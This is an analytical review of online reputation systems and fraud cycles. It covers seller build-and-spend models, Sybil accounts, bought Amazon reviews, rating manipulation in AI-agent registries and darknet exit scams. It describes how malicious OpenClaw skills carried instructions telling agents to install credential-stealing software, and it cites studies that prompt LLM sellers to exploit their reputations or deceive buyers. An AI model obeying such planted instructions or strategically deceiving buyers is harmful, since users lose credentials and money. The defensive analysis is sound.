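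A strategic seller can cheat and then erase the deal, leaving its record unchanged. It has a reason to be honest only if adding one more good deal to its record would raise its future earnings enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Good deals cannot keep raising earnings by that much, because there is a limit to how much buyers will pay or order even when they trust a seller completely. A strategic seller will therefore build a good record only up to a certain length.

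Buyers have to worry that a seller with a short, clean record is an old cheat that keeps erasing its history. Suppose 90% of sellers are honest and the other 10% are strategic, each seller makes 1,000 sales on average before it leaves, and every strategic seller has fewer than ten visible deals. Only about 1% of honest sellers would be new enough to have so few, so about 92% of the sellers with short records would be strategic. An honest newcomer would struggle to persuade anyone to buy.

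When sellers stay in business long enough, to trust a seller buyers would need a longer record than strategic sellers are willing to build. Some strategic sellers must therefore reveal themselves early, which keeps short, clean records believable. Pei shows that a strategic seller earns about as much in total as it would with no reputation. The few strategic sellers that build a long record earn more than they would by always being honest. Buyers are hardly worse off than if they had known from the start which sellers were strategic.

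Pei notes that the model also describes a large market where buyers and sellers meet at random. Such a market has little cycling, because long-lived strategic sellers cheat nearly all the time. The model's prediction that bad reviews will be much rarer than bad experiences does fit eBay. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis, who found that 99.3% of eBay's reviews were positive, although complaints to customer service were far more common than that figure would suggest. Buyers' fear of retaliation could produce the same gap even if no reviews were erased.

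Erasing records does more damage to cooperation when both sides can do it. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) studies a population whose anonymous members meet at random and can all erase parts of their records. If they live long enough and always gain by defecting, nearly everyone defects in every equilibrium. With lives of intermediate length, some cooperation can survive if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When defecting gains more against a defector, Pei finds no such cooperation in equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs. The same assumption about which gain is larger separates Liu and Skrzypacz's model from Pei's first model.

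### What sellers on eBay and Taobao do

Evidence from eBay is more consistent with sellers spending their reputations than with sellers repairing them. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) used the feedback histories of a panel of sellers and found that when a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect.

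If sellers behaved as Liu and Skrzypacz predict, they would behave well for a while after a visible bad deal, and the next negative rating should take longer to arrive. An earlier working-paper version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* offers a different explanation, in which a seller puts in less effort after the first negative rating because it has less reputation left to protect. Buyers may also complain more readily once somebody else has, which would speed up negative ratings even if the seller's conduct stayed the same.

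Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. We would expect this from sellers that plan to leave, since the prospect of future deals no longer deters them from cheating. But a business that is failing for other reasons might also ship late, collect complaints and close, so ratings alone cannot show whether a seller planned its exit.

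Sellers respond when buyers have better information about them. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied eBay after buyers' reports on sellers became more accurate. They found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, and concluded that the market improved mainly because existing sellers behaved better. Those sellers had therefore chosen to give at least some of the earlier bad service.

The best evidence on building a reputation comes from Taobao, a Chinese platform where small businesses sell to the public. Fan and colleagues studied a random 25% of its sellers, more than a million, from March 2010 to April 2011. Buyers could add a point to a seller's score, leave it unchanged or subtract a point, and Taobao turned the total into a grade. Sellers had to register with a national identity card, which made it hard to start again under a new name.

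The researchers compared each seller with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected the whole platform in a given month. To rule out the possibility that a good month raised both a seller's score and its revenue, they used the number of purchases each seller had made as a buyer. This number was related to the seller's score as a seller but, they argued, not to its luck in a particular month.

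For established sellers, moving up one grade raised monthly revenue by 38% and the chance of surviving another 12 months by about 9 percentage points, from an average of 79%. For new sellers, it reduced revenue by about 17%. They cut their prices to sell more items, apparently to reach the next grade sooner. New sellers with better grades were also less likely to survive.

Fan and colleagues followed one group of new sellers for about a year. As the sellers became established, they cut prices less and earned more from each improvement in their rating. This makes it less likely that new and established sellers differed simply because they were different kinds of business. It also shows that sellers give up income now for a reputation they hope to use later, as the build-and-spend models require. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives language-model sellers the same choice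 and suggests to them that they might build a reputation and "leverage it later".

The Taobao data do not show established sellers cheating. A 38% increase in revenue for each grade gives sellers a strong reason to protect their reputations, but it also indicates how much they could exploit. Taobao's scoring method may have weakened the incentive to behave well. If a seller with 10,000 points cheated ten buyers and each took a point away, it would still have 9,990. None of these studies follows individual sellers through several rounds of good and bad conduct, as a test of the full cycle would require.

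### When many sellers cheat at once

Even if every strategic seller went through the full cycle, their cycles would tend to fall out of sync. Suppose 1,000 sellers open on the same day, each makes an average of one sale a day at random times, and each cheats on every tenth sale. Fraud peaks at about 133 cases a day around day nine, then dips to about 88. The next peak, around day 20, is only about 104, so close to the long-run average of 100 that the cycle is hard to see in the market's total.

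If each seller instead made exactly one sale a day, there would be 1,000 frauds every tenth day and none in between, forever. AI agents could be closer to this pattern than human sellers are. Thousands of them may start at the same time, as the launch-day registrations on ERC-8004 suggest, and agents with the same model and prompt might cheat at the same point in their records. Irregular demand would still spread their frauds across different days unless something kept resynchronizing them.

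A shared event could lead many sellers to cheat at the same time. A platform might reset everyone's ratings, or a seasonal rush might bring orders so large that many sellers would gain more by cheating than by keeping their reputations. An announcement that the platform will close would give all sellers a reason to cheat at once, but only once. Even if such events recurred, the waves of fraud would have an outside cause, like the December wave in the earlier example, so they would not be a cycle.

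A true cycle would require buyers to react to fraud anywhere in the market. In the models of Liu and Skrzypacz, Knutsen, and Pei, buyers look only at the record of the seller they are dealing with. After a burst of fraud, real buyers may become wary of all sellers, including those with clean records. If cheating is more profitable when buyers are trusting, sellers that were about to cheat would then have reason to wait and keep building their records. Once buyers relaxed, many sellers would be ready to cheat at the same time. In a market like Pei's, however, the same wariness would make cheating more attractive, so a burst of fraud could lead to more fraud.

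A platform could look for waves of fraud across the market by sorting its fraud cases by date. To find sellers that repeatedly build and spend their reputations, it could sort the cases by how many honest sales the seller had made since it last cheated. This would reveal those sellers even if the market's fraud rate stayed constant.

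## Replaceable identities and false ratings

Sorting fraud cases by seller works only if each seller keeps the same account. On many platforms a new account costs almost nothing, so a seller with a bad record can abandon the old one and start again under another name, which is called an identity reset. A seller can also run several accounts at once and use some to praise the others. Accounts that appear independent but belong to one party are usually called Sybil identities.

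A seller can hide accurate bad ratings from buyers by starting over under a new identity, and it can add false good ratings through Sybil identities, which are extra accounts run by the same operator. People do both, but AI agents make it easier because one operator can start a thousand copies of an agent with a short script.

### Why honest newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how free new names affect cooperation. In their model, players meet at random in each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After each period, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

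If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. If players can change names freely, the rule fails, because a player can cheat, get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return in the next period as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection. Nobody would then want to cheat, and everyone could trust newcomers. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, and a single malicious player could shut down cooperation for fun.

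Treating newcomers badly is the arrangement that survives mistakes. A newcomer has to cooperate when it meets an established player, and the established player sometimes cheats it. If the population is large and few players leave in each period, the established player has to cheat in about half of these meetings. The newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 when it is cheated, so it loses about 1 per meeting on average. A player gains the same amount by cheating once, so nobody benefits from cheating and starting again as a newcomer.

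Established players recover only half of what newcomers lose, because cheating earns them 2 instead of 1. The other half is lost to the population as a whole. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better. To deter cheating, an established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Letting newcomers start with small deals wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

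The size of the loss depends on turnover. If a share $\alpha$ of players leaves in each period, the average payoff per period is about

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

compared with 1 under full cooperation. Players who stay for 100 periods on average lose about 0.5% of their payoff this way, and players who stay for only five lose 11%. A market where operators launch agents for a few jobs and then switch them off would be closer to the second case.

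Almost everyone who is treated badly as a newcomer is honest. The bad treatment deters players from deliberately resetting their identities, so nearly all newcomers are new players, and the rest are a few who made a mistake and had to start again. Human markets have similar customs. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and Friedman and Resnick cite a report that in online trading of *Magic* cards, the person without a reputation has to send a card first.

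### What a new identity has to cost

Suppose an honest seller earns 4 per sale and a cheat earns 6, but complaints make the cheat's account useless after five sales. Five honest sales earn 20 and leave the seller with an account it can keep using. Five frauds earn 30, but the seller then needs a new account. Honesty is therefore more profitable if a new account costs more than 10.

A seller that pays 10 for an account and makes 100 sales pays 0.1 a sale, or 2.5% of its income. The cheat would pay 2 a sale, but so would an honest seller that makes only five sales, and that is half of its income. An honest seller that makes only two sales loses money. Faster complaints would help all honest sellers, because an account would need to cost only a little more than 2 if buyers could expose a cheat after its first sale.

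A deposit could serve instead of a fee, or new sellers could charge 2 less on each of their first five sales. A cheat that changed accounts every five sales would then earn 4 a sale, no more than an established honest seller.

A single entry fee works badly when sellers differ. If some exploiters take on large jobs and gain 20 per fraud instead of 2, the fee has to be 100 to deter them, and a small honest seller needs 25 sales to earn it back. Friedman and Resnick point out that the best available fee will often exclude some honest participants and still fail to deter the exploiters who gain the most.

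One proposal is to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. The person creates a pseudonym, hides it with a cryptographic technique, and sends it to an intermediary with a request signed in their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not had one before and signs the hidden pseudonym without seeing it. The person then unhides the pseudonym, and the signature remains valid as a certificate. The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one. Honest participants have a reason to get a certificate because everyone distrusts those without one. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, since one operator can run any number of agents. An operator that sets up several companies would also have to be limited to one certificate for all of them.

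Distrust of newcomers could rise and fall. When it deters cheats from returning under new names, nearly all newcomers are honest, so a buyer that hires them at a slightly smaller discount gets good work from sellers that others avoid. If many buyers do this, the discount becomes too small to deter cheats, and they return. Buyers would then become suspicious again, much as buyers in the checking game resume their checks when fraud rises. Friedman and Resnick's players aren't tempted to treat newcomers better because they profit from treating them badly, whereas a buyer loses by turning away a good new seller.

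### Bought reviews on Amazon

Even a permanent account gives weak protection if the ratings attached to it are false. Amazon sellers can get false ratings without Sybil identities by paying real customers for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) identified products whose sellers were buying reviews through Facebook groups, then tracked the products' ratings and sales on Amazon.

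*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) describes how sellers buy fake reviews on Amazon. A seller posts a picture of a product in a private group. A member buys it on Amazon, leaves a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. On a typical day in 2020, about 23 of these groups were active, with around 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several. A rule that only customers can leave ratings would not have stopped these reviewers, because they had bought the products and their reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label.

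*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, examines about 1,500 products. In the weeks after a seller started recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not be the only cause of the gains. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Some sellers happened to recruit reviewers just before or during the deletion, and their ratings rose much less. Compared with these sellers' products, the other sellers' products improved in sales rank by about 16%.

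The benefit came long before any penalty. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but on average more than 100 days late. Delays like this make swings grow in the checking game, although the Amazon study by He doesn't test for that.

He and colleagues conclude that most of the products with bought reviews in their study were of low quality. If they had mainly been good new products trying to get noticed, the reviews could have been fairly harmless, like advertising. But the average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in the eight weeks after recruiting stopped, and the share of one-star reviews was 70% higher than before the campaign. The average fell partly because the false five-star reviews had stopped arriving, but that can't explain why it ended up below the 4.3 stars from before the campaign. Inflated ratings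 may also have raised customers' expectations, so that they judged the same product more harshly.

For a single product, this resembles one turn of the build-and-spend cycle, except that the seller bought its reputation instead of earning it. The study covers the weeks around the start and end of each campaign, so it doesn't show how often sellers repeat the process.

### Ratings of AI agents on three blockchains

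In the ERC-8004 registries for AI agents, a false rating costs a few cents or less, while on Amazon it costs a seller roughly the price of a product. One registry gives each agent an identity and a link to a profile, and another lets almost anyone rate the agent. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the main networks when Xiong and colleagues collected their data.

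They gathered every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers judged to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
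| Ratings from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The cost in the last row is the network fee for one rating, because one is enough for the median agent. The registry's own summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, lifting the average to a target *t* with ratings of 100 takes at least

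$$\frac{n(t-m)}{100-t}$$

of them. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more to reach 90. An agent with 100 such ratings needs 50 more, which would still cost only about 14 cents on Base. The same method could promote malicious add-ons for agents as easily as poor services.

The registry also accepts scores outside the range from 0 to 100, so a rival can destroy a reputation just as easily. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Buyers can't discard every score above 100, because some reviewers legitimately use the field for other quantities, such as an agent's revenue in dollars.

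The only firm restriction is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this with a second wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. An earlier draft of the Ethereum standard also required the agent to authorise each reviewer. This would have made sabotage by strangers harder, but an agent could still have authorised its owner's other wallets. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible and relied on other services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

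Few ratings had any visible connection to a real job. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Nobody verified the proofs, so even they were weak evidence that a job had taken place. Coordinated reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base that claimed a proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

### How far the evidence of coordination goes

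A new wallet needs some of the network's currency to pay for its first transaction. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had sent each reviewer's first funds, then traced those senders' first funds in the same way. They treated reviewers whose money led back to the same source as a coordinated group, even if they were active on different blockchains. They did not count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as a shared source, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

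This method can mistake independent reviewers for coordinated ones, because a currency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary wallet. It can also miss an exploiter who funds each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract.

The largest groups are unlikely to be coincidental, given their behaviour. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. The shared-source rule would not have linked these wallets because a contract funded them, so the main count may well miss similar groups.

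Coordinated ratings may come from sellers inflating their own scores, but they can also have other causes. The pattern on Ethereum fits score inflation. Coordinated reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid profile and offered a service. Removing their ratings lowered these agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points where other ratings remained. On BNB Smart Chain, however, removing coordinated ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base the median hardly changed. Coordinated reviewers on Base had also rated nearly all the rated agents that had no profile link, and buyers would have little reason to hire such agents. Some of these reviewers may be automated services that score every agent they find, or operators trying to make the registry look busy.

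The study also does not show that buyers lost money. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70. This is 259 times the cost of a false rating, but few people would plan a fraud for so little. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum up to June 9, found that about 95% of agents had no feedback from clients and that agents rarely rated each other. Much of what agents do never appears on a blockchain, so they may have more dealings and better grounds for trust than these records suggest.

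The registries also make it easy to reset an identity. On Ethereum, owners registered almost half of all agents in batches, up to 182 in one transaction, and 53% of agents never had a profile link. An owner could replace an account that has a bad record with an unused identity. But many batches have an innocent explanation. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues did not measure how many owners switch identities after a bad rating.

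A dishonest operator could buy an agent with a good reputation instead of building one, because each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay with it. Reputations also differ between blockchains. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were not significantly correlated. An agent with a poor record on one chain could show buyers its record on the other.

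### When fakes are too cheap for a cycle

Sellers have a reason to buy false ratings only while buyers believe ratings, which could produce a cycle. Suppose a false rating costs *c* and would bring a seller an extra profit of *G* if every buyer followed ratings. If only a share *s* of buyers follow them, the false rating pays when

$$s > \frac{c}{G}.$$

If a false rating costs $20 and could bring in $40, sellers stop buying them once fewer than half of buyers follow ratings. New ratings then become more accurate, buyers start to rely on them again, and sellers go back to buying false ones.

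False ratings cost $0.0027 and can gain $0.70, so they pay as long as at least 0.4% of buyers follow them. Ratings would stay unreliable until practically everyone ignored them, and even then the old false ones would remain on the blockchain. Very cheap fakes are therefore more likely to leave a reputation system permanently useless than to make it cycle between trust and exploitation. Buyers would have to judge every unfamiliar seller by the market average, which can drive out honest sellers, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

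### One seller behind many accounts

Sybil identities help a dishonest seller even if they never rate each other. A cheated buyer can avoid the account that cheated it, but the next account may belong to the same seller. If one seller runs three of a market's twelve accounts, a buyer it has cheated that picks another account at random returns to that seller 18% of the time. If the seller runs nine, this happens 73% of the time. The buyer then believes it has met two dishonest sellers and may reasonably conclude that most sellers cheat.

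Researchers have tested language models against this kind of attack in a simulated used-car market with twelve seller accounts and twelve buyers. One deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of the accounts and wrote their listings in several styles, which made the common owner harder to spot. Gemini 3 Flash played the sellers, and different models took turns as the buyers. Reputations were visible in some conditions but not in others. Each condition had only three runs of 50 rounds, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The models largely failed to protect the market from the deceiver, and larger models were not consistently better.

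The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a more sceptical buyer. It detected 92% of the deception, up from 88% before training, even as the deceiver's accounts grew to more than half of the market. During training, its rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%. It could buy at most one car per round, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean it was too suspicious.

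The rules of this market made resets attractive. A new account started with a reputation of 0.8 out of 1, and the deceiver replaced any account that fell below 0.3. An honest seller with a reputation of 0.7 therefore ranked below the deceiver's new account. Starting every new account at 0.3 would remove most of the benefit of a reset, but honest newcomers would also start at 0.3.

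## Whether recorded fraud waves are cycles

Recorded fraud can rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as a market gaining users, the police closing a site, or someone starting to count frauds that were previously left out. A record shows a cycle only if exploitation declined and then returned partly because of the decline. Most records of online fraud are too short to show a return, and hardly any contain the information needed to tell whether the decline helped cause it.

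### More protection and more cheating in China

*More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studies buyer protection on Eachnet, an early Chinese marketplace much like eBay. Under buyer protection, a platform compensates buyers whom sellers have cheated. In Eachnet's transaction records, stronger protection led to worse evaluations of sellers and was associated with slower market growth.

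Their explanation is that protected buyers trust more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and encourages opportunistic ones to cheat more. The checking game gives a similar result. If the platform refunds half of a cheated buyer's loss, checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of sellers cheat, up from 10% without the refund, so the equilibrium fraud rate doubles.

Eachnet therefore provides evidence that more trust can lead to more cheating, which is one link in a cycle. But trust rose because of the platform's policy, not because fraud had fallen earlier. A full cycle would also require buyers to withdraw and sellers to improve as a result. The slower growth is at most a hint that some buyers withdrew.

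A second study, *Seller Reputation* by Cai, Jin and colleagues, follows the complete selling history of 125,135 Eachnet sellers. Even before the site had a central feedback system, sellers with a longer successful record got more repeat business and reached more regions. After the system was introduced, their lead in repeat business shrank, while their lead in reaching new markets grew, probably because strangers could now see their records. Both changes followed a new rule and did not reverse.

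### Darknet markets that close with the money

Darknet markets are hidden sites where people trade drugs and other illegal goods for cryptocurrency. The operator usually holds the buyer's payment to the seller until the goods arrive, so both have to trust the operator. In an exit scam, the operator closes the site and keeps the money. The operators of Evolution, one of the largest of these markets, disappeared in March 2015 with bitcoin worth about $12 million.

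For any one market, this is a single rise and collapse. Records that cover many markets over several years show trade continuing after individual markets collapse. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, followed 16 markets for more than two years and found that total trade kept growing despite police operations and large frauds. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, examined 24 unexpected closures, some due to scams and others to police raids. Each time, users moved quickly to other markets, preferring the one with the most trade. The closures displaced users but did not end their willingness to trust another operator.

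One market's closure might still cause another's. Suppose an operator earns a 5% commission and holds each payment for half a month. Stealing the money it holds is then worth ten months of commission, whatever the size of the market. If a rival closes and its customers permanently double the operator's sales, the money held and the future commission both double, so stealing is still worth ten months of commission. But if the operator expects the new customers to leave soon, stealing becomes more tempting, because the money held is worth twenty months of the commission it expects to earn after they leave.

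If this explanation is right, exit scams should be most common in markets that have just taken in another market's users, and a police raid on one market should trigger exit scams in others as easily as an exit scam would. The movement of users fits this explanation, but users would move the same way if every operator had picked its closing date independently.

### The ClawHub campaign

The best documented fraud wave among AI agents took place in early 2026 and involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. OpenClaw can typically read files, run commands and use online accounts. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which are mainly written instructions for the agent. ClawHub, the public registry for skills, opened in January with fewer than 2,000, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

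Anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could publish an add-on. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious add-on to January 27 and three more to the next two days. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386, 354 of them from one account. Most malicious add-ons looked like useful tools, for example for cryptocurrency trading or office work, but came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and other credentials.

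Koi, another security company, published the first count a day later in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). It had examined all 2,857 add-ons then in the registry and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign.

ClawHub removed most of the malicious add-ons by hand. It also began to hide any add-on that three users had reported, though anyone with three accounts could use this rule to hide a competitor. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported on February 9 that ClawHub was also screening add-ons with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a scan could lead to approval, a warning, or a block on downloads, and VirusTotal would rescan every active add-on daily. OpenClaw warned that malicious instructions in ordinary language might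 not trigger a virus signature.

In the models, exploitation declines when it no longer benefits the exploiters because victims have learned to check or have left, but at ClawHub it declined because administrators deleted the listings. Publishers and users did not retreat. By February 16 the registry had passed 10,700 add-ons, nearly four times its size when Koi published the first count. ClawHub had a wave of fraud without any visible loss of trust, so it lacks the phase that would have to lead to the next wave in a cycle.

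The wave also did not spread the way a successful strategy does in evolutionary models. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy found (90%), so a few people with an automated upload script could have produced the whole rise without anyone copying them.

### Why the counts differ

| Published | Source | Malicious | What the source examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 add-ons in the registry |
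| February 5 | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages in the registry's history, including deleted ones |
| February 16 | Koi | 824 | A registry of more than 10,700 add-ons |

The largest count, Antiy's 1,184, came eleven days before the middle one, so the counts did not rise steadily over time. The case study of OpenClaw in *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) orders them by size and treats 1,184 as the latest figure, which makes the campaign appear to keep growing. Antiy's figure is a running total that includes packages ClawHub had already deleted. Dividing it by the 2,857 add-ons in Koi's first audit would give a malicious share of 41%, which nobody observed.

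Even Koi's two counts don't show whether the problem was growing. The number of malicious add-ons more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to just under 8%. If the second count includes add-ons that were no longer available, the malicious share of what users could install was even lower. Users' risk depends on that share and on which add-ons they choose, while the number is a better measure of how active the attackers were.

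The results also depend on how auditors define "malicious". *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 add-ons, found 49 likely malicious ones, about 2%. Koi's first audit covered a registry of nearly the same size and found a share six times higher. *ClawdPwned*'s auditors may have looked before the mass upload or after the deletions, or they may have required stronger evidence. A chart that combined different auditors' results would show swings even if the registry had not changed.

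### The boom and what the scanners missed

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides the longest record of the ClawHub registry, which held 33,399 add-ons on March 20, 65,175 on June 22 and 68,096 on July 14. Of the add-ons visible in June, 26,229 dated from March and 14,994 from April. By May, the monthly number had fallen to a fraction of the March peak.

The boom slowed but did not collapse. About 98% of the June add-ons were still there in July, along with roughly 4,500 new ones, or about 200 a day, compared with almost 850 a day in March. These figures cover add-ons of every kind, and the study doesn't count malicious ones separately over time. A fall in malicious uploads after March could therefore simply reflect a fall in all uploads.

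Scanner results can't easily fill the gap. Three scanners cover nearly the whole registry, but they often disagree. Of the 61,990 add-ons for which all three gave a result, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were "suspicious" ratings. The scanner built on a language model rated 22,862 add-ons suspicious and one malicious.

To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The reviewers flagged any add-on that gave a definite reason for human review, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious. The 180 came from 276 add-ons whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version, so the results may not hold for the whole registry.

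| Scanner | Share of problem add-ons it flagged | Share of acceptable add-ons it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis (rules applied to the files) | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

With error rates like these, a change of scanner can look like a wave of fraud. If a share *p* of add-ons has a real problem, a scanner that catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *w* of the rest will report

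$$ps + (1-p)w.$$

Suppose the share of add-ons with a problem stays at 10%. Static analysis would flag about 6% of the registry and the language model 23%, so a platform that switched from static analysis to the language model would record almost four times as many problem add-ons. A real improvement could also go unnoticed. If the true share fell from 10% to 5%, the share flagged by the language model would fall only from 23% to 21%, because most of its flags are mistakes.

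### Whether the fraud came back

Malicious add-ons returned to ClawHub, or perhaps never fully disappeared. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and found five that ClawHub had not blocked. One had a file so large that scanners tended to skip it. Two others made money in new ways, through referral links presented as financial advice and through a scheme to profit from the launch of a cryptocurrency.

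The remaining two, published on May 17, most closely resemble a second wave. They repeated the February method almost exactly, including the instruction to install something first, but used a different server and a different program to steal data. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other, so the attackers apparently didn't need a new method to get past the new screening.

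The researchers were looking for interesting cases, though, so the five add-ons they found don't show how many there were in the registry. Unit 42 also found that the server behind the original campaign was still active more than three months after its exposure. Some attackers had evidently kept going, which makes it harder to call the May uploads a return.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger campaign, in which a malicious add-on was installed more than 1.7 million times during July 2026 through skills.sh, a different marketplace. The platforms that hosted it removed it within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies survived in other collections and on users' machines. A registry's list of malicious add-ons can therefore shrink while the harm continues.

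This might be displacement, as on the darknet, if screening at ClawHub pushed attackers towards a less guarded marketplace. It might equally be the work of people who had never used ClawHub. To tell which, investigators would need to check whether the accounts, servers or payments behind the two campaigns were linked. Even a proven link would show only that attackers had moved to a new target, not that users had become less careful.

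### Four explanations for the wave

Growth in users explains the timing of the first wave fairly well. OpenClaw took its current name on January 29 and gained 60,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) in four days, and the mass upload came in the middle of this rush. But the first malicious add-on appeared two days before the name change. A later surge of interest, mainly from China, lasted from March 3 to March 24. If fraud follows users, malicious uploads should have risen again then. Nobody has published a count for those weeks that used the same method as the February counts.

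New tools probably made the campaign cheaper but didn't determine when it happened. Antiy suspects that AI wrote the long, convincing documentation that came with the add-ons, but the stolen-data business behind them was older. Koi identified the main program for Macs as an existing product that criminals rent by the month, and the trick of persuading victims to run a harmful command had been common since 2024. The new element was a registry full of agents with access to their users' accounts.

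Better detection can't account for the jump in uploads on January 31, because an upload keeps its date however late somebody discovers it. Detection could explain much of what was recorded afterwards, because several companies started searching only after the campaign became news. Li, Shu and colleagues suggest that more researchers looking for flaws may also partly explain a burst of nine entries between March 18 and 21 in a tracker of OpenClaw's own security flaws.

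Only fading vigilance would make this a cycle like the one in the checking game, and that explanation has the least support. ClawHub added checks after February, and on June 1 it announced a further screening partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The May add-ons got through while checking was increasing.

Users may have behaved differently from the platform. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the add-ons had neither a star nor a comment in June, although most of those they could read contained signs that they could do sensitive things, such as run commands or use the network. Li, Shu and colleagues cite a finding by Microsoft that most users let OpenClaw carry out whole types of action without asking. These findings are evidence of low vigilance at one moment, but they don't establish that users had been more careful in February and then relaxed.

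Attackers and scanners could also be in a cycle, in which attackers find a way around each new filter and their success leads to a better one. The oversized file fits this pattern, but the two May add-ons do not, because they used the old method. One filter and a few evasions would in any case be only the first round of such a cycle.

### What data would separate them

The explanations differ in what should change first and in what happens to the malicious share of new uploads, provided that somebody measures it the same way throughout:

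| Explanation | Malicious share of new uploads | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| More users | Steady, if honest publishers respond to the growth as strongly as attackers | The number of active users |
| New tools for fraud | Rises, in other registries too | The cost or method of an attack |
| Better detection | Steady | The scanner, or the number of people searching |
| Fading vigilance | Rises | Checks per installation fall |

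A registry could measure the share of new uploads that are fraudulent by drawing a random sample each month and having people judge it by fixed rules, without knowing which month it came from. A sample of 500 would be enough to distinguish a share of 12% from one of 6%, but reliably distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 2,500. Two reviewers could probably handle 500 uploads a month, but reviewing 2,500 would be a serious expense.

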